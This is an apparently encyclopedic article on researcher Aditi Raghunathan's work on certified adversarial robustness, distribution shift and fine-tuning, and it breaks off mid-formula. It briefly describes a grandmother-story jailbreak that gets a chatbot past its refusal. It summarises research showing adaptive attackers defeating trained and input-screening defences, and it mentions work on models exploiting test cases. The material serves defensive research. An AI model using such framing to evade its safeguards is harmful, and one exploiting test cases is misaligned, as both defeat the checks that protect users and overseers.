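# Aditi Raghunathan on certified robustness, distribution shift and fine-tuning

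## Raghunathan's career and what she means by robustness and reliability

Aditi Raghunathan is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies why machine-learning models fail in conditions that differ from their training. She is best known for proofs that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) resists every attack of a given kind, and for an account of how further training can damage a pretrained model.

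She earned a BTech in computer science at IIT Madras in 2016 and a PhD at Stanford in 2021 under Percy Liang, with a thesis that won Stanford's Arthur Samuel Best Thesis Award, according to *Aditi Raghunathan*, her guest profile from the TWIML podcast. She was then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley AI Research. Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* lists her as a 2022 early career fellow of AI2050, a philanthropic programme that funds research on hard problems in AI. She is an assistant professor in Carnegie Mellon's Computer Science Department, according to the biography for her April 2026 Princeton talk, *Principled Methods for Reliable AI at Scale*. She also leads Carnegie Mellon's AI Reliability Lab, according to the university's *Five CMU Faculty Members Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows* (February 2026).

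Her most prominent recent prize is an Outstanding Paper award at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), listed in ICML's *Awards detail*. The winning paper, *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports that models trained to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time gave less varied and less original output on small artificial tasks than models trained to predict many tokens together. Raghunathan is the last of its four authors. All 67 entries on ML Anthology's page *Raghunathan, Aditi* have co-authors.

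### How a model learns, and why a test score can mislead

Training starts with a model, a function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers run it on examples with known answers, measure how wrong its outputs are (the loss), and use an algorithm to adjust the parameters until the average loss is low. For an image classifier, the answers are usually labels that people supplied. For most language models, the answer is the next token of a text, so any text can serve as training data. The engineers then test the model on examples they kept out of training.

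Standard theory justifies relying on that test by assuming that the training examples, the test examples and all the model's later inputs are independent draws from one probability distribution, $P$. Under this assumption, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of accuracy on $m$ test examples differing from the true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With 10,000 test examples, the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one at least 95% of the time. But the inequality doesn't limit how badly the model does on inputs from some other distribution $Q$.

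A distribution shift is a difference between $P$ and $Q$. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on data like the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data that differs from it. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a 2023 interview, Raghunathan says that the assumption of a single distribution often fails in real use. Her example is a self-driving car that encounters a distracted driver.

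Most large models now go through at least two stages of training. Pretraining comes first and takes longest, on large and varied data. Fine-tuning follows: developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, chosen for a task or a behaviour such as producing less toxic text. Fine-tuning is also the usual cure for a known gap. If a driving dataset has too many sunny days, engineers collect pictures of snowy ones and train a little more on those. (Raghunathan hoped that models of images and text together might spare them the trip, by editing the representation of a summer scene until it resembled a winter one.)

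She calls this malleability both a feature and a bug. Without it nobody could correct a model, but a model fine-tuned on narrow data often loses abilities it gained from the broad pretraining data. The two stages also make "training data" ambiguous, because an image far outside the fine-tuning set may closely resemble thousands in the pretraining data. Her work on fine-tuning examines whether the model still makes good use of what it learned from those images.

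### Robustness, reliability, and two ways to fail

Raghunathan uses "robustness" to mean good performance on test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. When asked for examples, she described four failures. Small stickers can make a car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Typos can get toxic text past a filter. A medical model trained on patient data from some hospitals does badly at a new hospital, where the equipment or demographics differ slightly. A chatbot that should refuse to explain bomb-making may do so if the explanation is framed as a grandmother's story about her years at the factory, a kind of trick known as jailbreaking.

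These cases mix two problems that call for different mathematics. Nobody at the new hospital is trying to fool the model; its patients and scanners merely differ. What matters there is the average loss $\ell$ of the model $f$ on inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$ from the new distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

The person with the stickers picks the input, and picks it because it makes the model fail. Here the relevant quantity takes an ordinary input and then the worst change within some allowed set $A(x)$:

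$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

A failure that occurs on one in a million inputs barely changes the first quantity but can determine the second, because an attacker needs only one bad point in $A(x)$. With enough labelled data from the new hospital, anyone can estimate the first quantity by sampling. Sampling can't settle the second, because a search that finds no successful attack may have missed one, which is why her early work sought proofs. Her definition of robustness can include attacks if the attacker's inputs are treated as another distribution, but it would be an unusual one because it changes whenever someone retrains the model, while the data from hospital scanners does not.

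The typos are a borderline case, because a careless typist and someone who misspells an insult to get it past the filter may submit the same string. Only the person evading the filter will try again with another spelling.

She uses "reliability" for the wider property, which includes robustness as well as factual accuracy, not amplifying bias and not producing toxic content. If a language model answers a factual question correctly but gives a different answer to a light paraphrase, she counts that as a failure of robustness. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every phrasing has a different defect but is still unreliable. She concedes that the distinctions are blurry, as her own chatbot example shows. The harmful output is one of the wider reliability problems, but the chatbot produces it because an unusual prompt gets past its refusal, which is a robustness problem.

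Other researchers now define reliability slightly differently. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which scores AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), counts robustness and safety as parts of reliability but adds consistency, meaning whether an agent that can do a task does it every time. An agent can be inconsistent even without distribution shift. If it succeeds on 80% of independent attempts, it will almost always succeed at least once in five tries, but it will succeed on all five only about a third of the time. Across 24 months of model releases, the team found that accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. That pattern fits Raghunathan's general complaint about test scores, though much of what the team measured falls outside the examples she gave in 2023.

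### Spherical cows

If test scores can rise while something important fails to improve or gets worse, researchers need another way to detect the problem. Schmidt Sciences' *When AI Leaves the Lab, What Can We Trust?*, a profile from the funder's 2025 report, describes a case from Raghunathan's work in which a language model came to rely less on new information it was given while its benchmark scores rose.

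Her preferred way to look for such things is named after the spherical cow, which a physicist assumes in an old joke about helping a dairy farmer. In ICML's *Beyond benchmarks*, the abstract of her talk at a 2025 workshop on small-scale methods, she argues that static benchmarks cannot capture messy qualities such as creativity or the ability to adapt. She proposes building the simplest artificial setting in which the quality still makes sense, finding out what goes wrong there, and then checking whether the same thing happens in real models. She credits this method with the discovery that pretraining on more text can leave a model worse after fine-tuning. She and her collaborators first worked out the effect in simplified models and then observed it in a real one.

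The prize-winning paper on next-token prediction is a full example of the method. Originality is very hard to measure in a model trained on most of the internet, because nobody can be sure that an idea wasn't in the training data, and judges disagree about what is creative. So Nagarajan and colleagues built small artificial settings in which they knew all of the model's training data. They used two kinds of creativity described by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden: combinational, which means finding new links between familiar things, and exploratory, which means making new patterns under fixed rules.

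Their simplest task is modeled on a pun. In the riddle about which shoes spies wear, "sneakers" connects two words that otherwise have little to do with each other, and whoever writes the riddle must think of the punchline before the question. The researchers took a graph of parents and children and, without showing it to the model directly, trained the model on strings of two siblings followed by their parent. The model then had to generate new triplets of the same form. If the parent came first, each token would follow easily from those before it. Because the parent comes last, the model has to choose a second sibling that shares a parent with the first before it has written the parent.

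In a harder task, the model must produce three points in a graph that are all connected to one another. In two more, it must produce a shuffled list of links that join up into a ring or a line. For example, the pairs 3–7, 5–2, 7–5 and 2–3 form a ring, but you can't tell this from any single pair. The authors argue that for some of their tasks, no token order would suit next-token learning.

The score is the share of generated strings that are coherent, absent from the training set and distinct from one another. Suppose a model generates 1,000 strings and 600 are coherent, meaning that they obey the rule. If 200 of those are copies from the training set and the other 400 include only 250 different strings, the score is 0.25.

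Ordinary next-token training gives the model the correct earlier tokens while it predicts each next one. The main alternative in the paper, teacherless training, hides them, so the model must predict the whole string from the prompt. In a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model, teacherless training raised the score and reduced copying on all four tasks. Diffusion models, which refine all positions of a string together instead of generating them from left to right, also did better than next-token training.

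A second finding is that language models can produce varied output from a random string in the input. They usually rely on temperature sampling, which draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. The researchers instead attached a random string to the start of each training example. At test time, they gave the model a new random string and had it pick the likeliest token at every step. This "seed-conditioning" matched temperature sampling and in some cases beat it. The researchers conjecture that settling on one idea first and then writing it out may be easier than keeping many ideas open at every token.

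The paper gives a measured account of what this shows about language models in general. It presents the result as one about inefficient use of data, in which next-token learning "occurs but is mediocre". Raghunathan is blunter in the abstract of her 2026 invited talk, *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, where she says that next-token learning simply fails to plan. The experiments support only the paper's more careful wording.

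Tasks this simplified may leave out the part of the real problem that matters. Nagarajan and colleagues largely admit this. Their tasks reward new strings from a distribution that the model has already sampled, which they call a far simpler kind of novelty than the real world requires, and they set aside transformative creativity, the third kind Boden describes. A large model also has resources that the small tasks exclude. For example, it can write out a plan before it answers, but the tasks require planning to stay implicit.

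The method's second step, the test on real models, is meant to answer this objection, but the evidence from it is partial. In the same talk, Raghunathan reports that repeated attempts at mathematics problems tend to reproduce the same errors, and that a prefix which steers the model towards distinct lines of reasoning makes the search four times as efficient. This extends the point about randomness to a practical problem. It does not support the larger claim, that next-token training is what limits originality, because the prefix changes how the model explores and the abstract compares training objectives only on the small artificial tasks.

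Failures observed directly in large models go out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, re-ran 50 widely cited findings on 20 models and judged that 44% had expired and another 34% had weakened. Most of the expired findings were simple capability failures, such as miscounting letters. This gives some reason to look for causes, as Raghunathan does, instead of collecting errors. But the reason is not conclusive, because the weakened findings include limits that Queen and Zou call structural, such as the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot supply "B is A". Even a limit with a good explanation can shrink as models change, so her results on small models also need repeating on new ones.

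### What her public record covers

Nearly everything Raghunathan has said in public concerns technical work. Several of her recent papers directly address safety, including how readily language models exploit test cases and how to monitor a fine-tuned model through its weights. In the abstract of her Princeton talk, she argues that attempts to repair reliability after training fail, and ends with the challenges that arise as models become agents and take part in high-stakes decisions. According to ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*, her group's funders include Apple, Google and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long supported AI safety research. Carnegie Mellon University also lists her among the faculty of a centre for AI measurement that it runs with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither the funding nor the affiliation establishes her position on policy.

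On 17 July 2025 she sat on a panel at ICML with Anca Dragan, David Duvenaud and Siva Reddy about what reasoning models and goal-directed behaviour mean for AI safety. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, hosted it, according to ICML's *AI Safety Social*. The sources consulted contain no statement by Raghunathan about catastrophic risk, timelines or regulation, either from the panel or from elsewhere.

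## Proving that a classifier resists every attack of a given kind

Raghunathan's early work at Stanford dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. The attacker needs only one such input to succeed. For image classifiers, the change can be too small for a person to see. Researchers proposed many defences that stopped the attacks known at the time, but other researchers then found stronger attacks. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explained why this kept happening and proposed a solution.

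An attack can miss the worst input in the allowed region, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training a model to reduce this lower bound may make the model robust, or may only make the attack fail to find damaging inputs. The fast gradient sign method, for example, measures the slope of the model's output at the original image and takes one step in the direction that looks worst. Training against it can leave the output nearly flat at each training image but sharply curved a short distance away. The slope then gives no useful direction, even though a damaging input still exists nearby.

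A guarantee needs an upper bound on how much any attack in the region can raise a wrong answer's score relative to the right answer's. If the right answer still scores higher under this bound, no attack in the region can succeed, and the proof of this is called a certificate. Computing the worst case exactly would also work, but at the time it could take hours for one image on a network with a few hundred hidden units.

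### From a linear classifier to a hidden layer

Let $f(x)$ be the margin of the wrong class, meaning its score minus the score of the right class. The classifier is correct while $f(x)$ is negative. Suppose the attacker may change each feature of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, and call the resulting region $B_\varepsilon(x)$. If the classifier is linear, with weight difference $w$ between the two classes, the attacker's best move is to push every feature in the direction of its weight's sign:

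$$\max_{\tilde x\in B_\varepsilon(x)} f(\tilde x)=f(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

If $w=(2,-1,0.5)$ and the margin is $-0.6$, then with $\varepsilon=0.1$ the margin can rise by at most $0.1\times(2+1+0.5)=0.35$, to $-0.25$, so the input has a certificate. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, an attacker can raise the margin by 0.7, to $+0.1$, by raising the first and third features by 0.2 and lowering the second by 0.2. The bound is exact here, and the answer flips at $\varepsilon\approx0.17$.

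A network with a hidden layer has a different slope at each point. Raghunathan and her co-authors therefore bounded the slope over the whole region:

$$f(\tilde x)\le f(x)+\varepsilon\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\|\nabla f(x')\|_1$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, as in the linear case. The inequality holds because the change in $f$ between two points is the integral of its slope along the line joining them.

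Finding the steepest slope is itself hard. Write the network as $f(x)=v^\top\sigma(Wx)$, where $W$ holds the weights into $m$ hidden units and $v$ the difference between the two classes' output weights. The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The gradient is then $W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,\sigma'(Wx')$, and each entry of $\sigma'$ is a switch: 1 if the unit is on, 0 if it is off. The method lets each switch $s_i$ take any value from 0 to 1, even if no real input could produce that combination. It also uses the fact that $\|z\|_1$ is the largest value of $t^\top z$ over vectors $t$ with entries between $-1$ and 1. For an input with $d$ features, the slope is therefore at most

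$$\max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$$

Letting the switches vary freely makes the bound less precise. If two hidden units both compute $\max(x,0)$ and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always zero and no attack can change it. But the bound allows one unit to be on while the other is off, so it permits a slope of 1.

The remaining problem involves products of unknowns. It resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard task of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 how to approximate MAXCUT with a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices that computers can solve efficiently, and the same method works here. If we rescale $s$ to run from $-1$ to 1, and stack 1, $t$ and $s$ into one vector $y$ of length $D=d+m+1$, the objective becomes $\tfrac14 y^\top My$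 for a symmetric matrix $M$ built from the weights. This equals $\tfrac14\langle M,yy^\top\rangle$, where the brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries.

The matrix $yy^\top$ is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues), its diagonal entries are at most 1, and it has rank one. Only the rank condition makes the problem hard. A semidefinite relaxation drops it and allows any matrix $P$ that meets the other two:

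$$f(\tilde x)\le f(x)+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\max_{P\succeq 0,\;\mathrm{diag}(P)\le 1}\langle M,P\rangle$$

The maximum now runs over a larger set, so it can overestimate the danger but never underestimate it. It also doesn't depend on $x$, so one computation per pair of classes covers every image.

That computation still took about ten minutes per pair, far too long to repeat at each step of training. The authors avoided it with the dual form of the problem. For any vector $c$,

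$$\langle M,P\rangle\le D\,\lambda_{\max}^{+}\big(M-\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)+\sum_j\max(c_j,0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}^{+}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. To see why, split $M$ into $M-\mathrm{diag}(c)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(c)$. The first part contributes at most its largest eigenvalue times the sum of $P$'s diagonal, which is at most $D$. The second contributes at most the sum of the positive $c_j$. Every choice of $c$ gives a valid bound, and the best choice matches the semidefinite program exactly. The training algorithm can therefore add the right-hand side to the ordinary loss and adjust $c$ together with the network's weights. Each step needs only a few largest eigenvalues, and a valid certificate exists throughout training.

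Raghunathan and her coauthors tested this on a network with 500 hidden units, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test digits. Its certificate proves that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, can raise the error above 35%. A strong attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, raised the error to 16%, so the true worst-case error is between 16% and 35%. Training the network on the certificate was essential to getting a useful guarantee. A network of the same design trained against PGD had only 11% error under that attack, but the certificate could prove almost nothing about its worst-case error.

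J. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong independently developed a similar method at about the same time. They bounded the worst case with a separate linear program for each input, and their method already worked for deeper networks. They proved that the error of a four-layer convolutional network (a design suited to images) was at most 5.7%, a much stronger guarantee than 35%.

### Deeper networks

By the time of the follow-up, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), one team's attacks had broken seven of the defences published at a single 2018 conference. The follow-up replaced the bound on the slope with constraints that describe the network itself. The output $z$ of a ReLU with input $x$ is the only value that satisfies $z\ge0$, $z\ge x$ and $z(z-x)=0$. These constraints are linear or quadratic, so the same matrix relaxation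 applies to any number of layers.

Kolter and Wong's linear relaxation bounds each unit separately. The new semidefinite relaxation also uses the links between units that share inputs. For random weights, with $m$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, the linear bound is at least $md/2$, while the semidefinite bound grows only like $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$.

The table compares the certificates on 1,000 test digits, again with changes of at most 0.1. It gives the share of digits that PGD caused the classifier to mislabel, followed by the share that each certificate did not cover.

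| | Network from *Certified Defenses* | Kolter and Wong's two-layer network | Four-layer network trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| New semidefinite bound | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear bound | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Earlier slope bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The older certificates were useful only on networks trained to suit them. The new one cut the bound on the earlier network from 35% to 20% without retraining, and gave a meaningful guarantee for a network trained only against an attack.

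The semidefinite relaxation was slow, taking about 25 minutes per digit on a four-core processor, compared with five minutes for the linear bound. At that rate, 1,000 digits take one machine more than 17 days. Standard solvers couldn't handle the relaxation for convolutional networks. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied a restricted version of the attack problem and proved that the relaxation is exact for networks with one hidden layer under mild assumptions, but found that it is usually loose for networks with several.

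Raghunathan also worked on certificates for text. Jia, Raghunathan, Göksel and Liang (2019) trained models with a proven limit on how much harm an attacker can do by replacing any words in a sentence with listed substitutes. Jones, Jia, Raghunathan and Liang (2020) defended against typos by giving words and their likely misspellings the same code before passing them to the classifier.

### Certification in 2025 and 2026

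Later tools mostly use other methods. None of the seven tools ranked in the annual competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists semidefinite programming among its main methods. The winner, α,β-CROWN, carries linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, which is fast on graphics processors. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as a particular ReLU being on or off, and bounds each case separately, which can recover the lost precision with enough splitting.

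The 2025 benchmarks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks let the attacker change only one pixel, so size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with today's language models, had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers had cut the number of layers to make verification feasible, and the networks classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The two-billion-parameter Gemma model in the next-token experiments is more than 25,000 times as large as these transformers. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

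The verifiers can also contain errors. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one benchmark exists specifically to test the verifiers.

Certification has gone furthest for small networks with a few inputs and a precise safety rule. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run the winning tool on networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, which give aircraft steering advice to avoid collisions. The example requires the company's 2026 software release or later.

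### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Most practical defences still rely on adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the data during training and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, ordinary training gives 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images but only 0.8% under an attack that changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. A standard form of adversarial training raises accuracy under this attack to 45.8% but lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%.

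Some researchers had argued that robustness and accuracy conflict in principle, or that the models were too simple to achieve both. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, reply that people classify these images accurately and don't notice the changes, so an accurate and robust classifier exists. Deep networks are also flexible enough to represent one. Raghunathan and her colleagues found that the accuracy gap shrinks as the training set grows, and they attribute the gap to limited data.

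They demonstrate the effect with a linear model of three features. The correct weights on the first two are 1 and 0, and the only training example involves just the third. A learner that picks the smallest weights consistent with its data sets the first two to 0 and 0. If the training data gains a correctly labelled example in which the first two features equal 1 and the third equals 0, the first two weights must sum to 1, and the smallest such pair is 0.5 and 0.5. This improves the first weight but worsens the second. If the first two features are uncorrelated and their average squares in ordinary data are 1 and 9, the mean squared error rises from 1 to $0.25\times1+0.25\times9=2.5$. The error rises because the learner keeps the weights small without accounting for which features matter most.

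Unlabeled data can supply that information. In robust self-training, engineers first train an ordinary model on the labeled examples and use it to label a large pool of new inputs. They then train a second model on all the data, with attacks. The first model's labels are good enough because it is accurate on ordinary inputs, even though it is vulnerable to attack. Training on the new inputs keeps the second model's answers close to the first's on the kind of data that actually occurs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with noise-free labels and unlimited unlabeled data, the method never increases ordinary error, and that error under attack equals ordinary error.

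Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, had already tried the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images. Accuracy under the strongest attack they ran was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best comparable method without the extra data. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.9% to 89.7%, which roughly halved the gap with ordinary training.

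The 62.5% was measured against particular attacks, so accuracy against the strongest possible attack could be lower. To get a guarantee, the same paper used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Adding the unlabeled images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%. But the guarantee covered only changes of up to 2/255, a quarter of the size in the attack tests, and accuracy on unaltered images was 80.7%.

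Labeling the extra images added little. On photographs of house numbers, adding 531,000 unlabeled images raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), an independent study, reports that unlabeled data gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labeled examples.

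The CIFAR-10 experiment had favourable conditions, however. The extra images came from the same collection that CIFAR-10 was made from, and the team used a classifier to select the relevant ones. The method still helped when only half of the extra images were relevant, but a hospital with a rare type of scan may have no similar collection to draw on.

### Deciding what to prevent

A certificate covers only the kinds of changes it is defined for. Stickers on a stop sign are visible and change some pixels by far more than 0.1, so a certificate for small changes doesn't cover them. Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that many successful attacks make visible changes, and that nobody had a good way to describe such changes mathematically.

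This problem is worse for chatbots, because the defender wants to prevent a kind of output. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition*, divide any defence into two stages: defining which outputs are unsafe, and enforcing that definition. They argue that researchers spend most of their effort on enforcement, although definition is harder. To test enforcement alone, they used an indisputable definition, under which an output is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". Every defence they tested that trained the model or screened its inputs failed against attackers who adapted to it, while a simple check of the output enforced the rule perfectly.

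They conclude that checking outputs is already a strong defence if the definition of unsafe output is good, and that no method of enforcement can help if it is bad. Checking outputs does add computing time and makes it harder to show an answer as the model writes it. Their evidence that current definitions are bad comes from safety benchmarks, some of which count an answer as unsafe because it lacks a phrase such as "I'm sorry". When the team used one benchmark's harm classifier as a filter, it rejected 64.3% of a model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

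One objection is that harm often depends on context and so can't be judged from the output alone. An email asking an employee to reset a password is routine if the IT department sends it, but the same words are fraudulent coming from a thief. Kim and colleagues recognise that safety can depend on the prompt, but they restrict their argument to text that is harmful whatever the input.

If harm depends on who is asking and why, defining it is even harder than they suggest. But the objection also weakens the claim that enforcement is easy once the definition is right. The check for "purple" works because it requires only the output. A perfect definition of fraud would refer to the sender's intentions, which a filter on the chatbot's answers can't observe.

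## How fine-tuning can harm a model under distribution shift

Raghunathan's work on distribution shifts that involve no attacker centres on fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that fine-tuning can raise in-distribution (ID) accuracy while lowering out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

They compared two ways to adapt a network. The network's earlier layers compute features, a representation of the input, and its last layer, the head, turns the features into an answer. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the layers, usually starting from a random head. Linear probing trains only the head and leaves the features fixed. Full fine-tuning was the standard choice because it generally gives higher ID accuracy.

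### How the features become distorted

Kumar and colleagues analysed the simplest network that has both parts, $f(x)=v^\top Bx$. The matrix $B$ turns an input of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, and the head $v$ weights them. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds their answers, the squared loss is $\|XB^\top v-Y\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to $B$ is

$$2\,v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X$$

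Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all of them, then $Xu=0$ and no training step changes $Bu$. So fine-tuning changes the features only in directions that the training data cover. Kumar and colleagues call this distortion. The head changes at the same time to fit the new features, so it no longer fits the old ones, which remain in the directions the training data don't cover.

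Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is $x_1+x_2$ and pretraining has already found exactly this feature. The only training input is $(1,0)$, with answer 1. Linear probing sets the head to 1, and the model then correctly answers 1 on the unseen input $(0,1)$.

Full fine-tuning starts with the head $v$ at 0 and the feature weights $(b_1,b_2)$ at $(1,1)$. The training input has no second component, so $b_2$ stays at 1. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, $v$ grows at a rate proportional to $b_1$, and $b_1$ at a rate proportional to $v$, so $b_1^2-v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1. Training ends when $vb_1=1$. Together these equations give $v=0.786$ and $b_1=1.272$. The model is right on $(1,0)$, but on $(0,1)$ it predicts $vb_2=0.786$, which is too low. Stopping earlier would make this error larger, because $v$ would be smaller. If the head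 had started at 2, the prediction on $(0,1)$ would be 1.817, which is too high.

The paper's main theorem extends this to any number of features. Where fine-tuning has not changed the features, the model is right only if its head is close to the ideal one. A random head starts far from the ideal, and moving it close enough changes the features on the training directions so much that the model is wrong there. The model therefore gets some inputs wrong at every point in training. The minimum error the theorem guarantees grows with the starting head's distance from the ideal and shrinks as the pretrained features get worse.

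This suggests a remedy that Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT, which trains the head by linear probing and then fine-tunes the whole model starting from that head. In the example, LP-FT begins the second stage with $v=1$ and zero loss, so the gradient is zero, the parameters don't change, and the answer on $(0,1)$ stays correct. The proof that LP-FT avoids distortion covers only perfect pretrained features, and with those, linear probing alone is already perfect. The evidence for adding the second stage therefore comes from experiments.

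### Results on ten shifts

The experiments used image classifiers. In one, the training images were sketches and the test images were photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, the "bear" category contained black bears and sloth bears in training but brown bears and polar bears in the test. Others moved from North American satellite images to African and European ones, or from standard photo collections to variants of them. The averages, in per cent, were:

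| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Three of the ten shifts account for most of the 7-point average OOD gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing. On the sketches, linear probing reached 79.7% and full fine-tuning 55.5%. Linear probing also led by about 18 points on two variants of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Full fine-tuning won on the two shifts whose test sets most closely imitate the original data. It also won on the bears and other animals, by 71% to 66%, when the team used a weaker pretrained model. Both exceptions fit the theory, which assumes good pretrained features and a large shift.

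The team also tested the explanation. Full fine-tuning with early stopping still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing, even when the team used the OOD labels to choose the stopping point and learning rate. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of ID examples by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD examples by 0.0167. ID features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear model the uncovered directions do not move at all. The stronger evidence is that LP-FT moved both sets of features only about a twentieth as far.

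### Keeping the pretraining loss

*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Raghunathan's group, describes another way to protect the features. Goyal and colleagues worked with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. Its contrastive loss rewards the model for scoring each image's own caption above the other captions in the batch, and each caption's own image above the other images. Most developers replace this loss with an ordinary classification loss when they fine-tune CLIP. Goyal and colleagues kept it, turning each label into a caption such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

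Across seven OOD datasets, this method beat full fine-tuning by an average of 4.2 points. Compared with LP-FT, it was 1.2 points more accurate ID but about equally accurate OOD. When the team averaged each fine-tuned model's weights with the original CLIP weights, the method beat LP-FT by 1.3 points OOD. Accuracy fell when they kept the captions but switched to the classification loss, so the captions alone do not explain the gain. Goyal and colleagues leave the reason open.

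Their baseline also adds to the distortion account by showing that full fine-tuning can reduce OOD accuracy even without a random head. They started from a head built from CLIP's own caption scores, and OOD accuracy on the ImageNet variants still fell from 58.7% to 54.8%. That head was only 68.3% accurate on ImageNet itself, so training still had to change it a lot.

### When LP-FT helps

Later results on LP-FT are mixed. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that LP-FT also beat full fine-tuning on out-of-distribution data in language models, and changed the features less. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studies sites, such as hospitals, that train a shared model without pooling their data. It proves, in a simplified setting, that when one site adapts the shared model to its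 own data, LP-FT performs no worse than full fine-tuning across all the sites.

But *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found LP-FT generally ineffective for large pretrained vision models with little labelled data, because updating the whole model still hurt performance. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reverses the original ranking. Across six training domains, linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy of seven methods, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. Kumar and colleagues' conditions allow for this result, since fixed features that suit a task badly limit linear probing's accuracy both in and out of distribution. But those conditions are hard to check in advance, so a developer can't assume that LP-FT will work best.

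*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that repeated LP-FT runs of BERT, a language model, ended in more similar solutions than repeated runs of full fine-tuning. LP-FT may help partly by avoiding some bad solutions, but combining several similar models gains little.

### Predicting OOD accuracy without labels

To choose between these methods, a developer needs to know their OOD accuracy, and measuring it normally takes labels from the new setting. Raghunathan and her collaborators found that unlabelled data is sometimes enough. Their method builds on a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, a paper she co-wrote, found in more than 3,000 trained models. For many pairs of datasets, a model's ID accuracy predicts its OOD accuracy almost exactly:

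$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})+b$$

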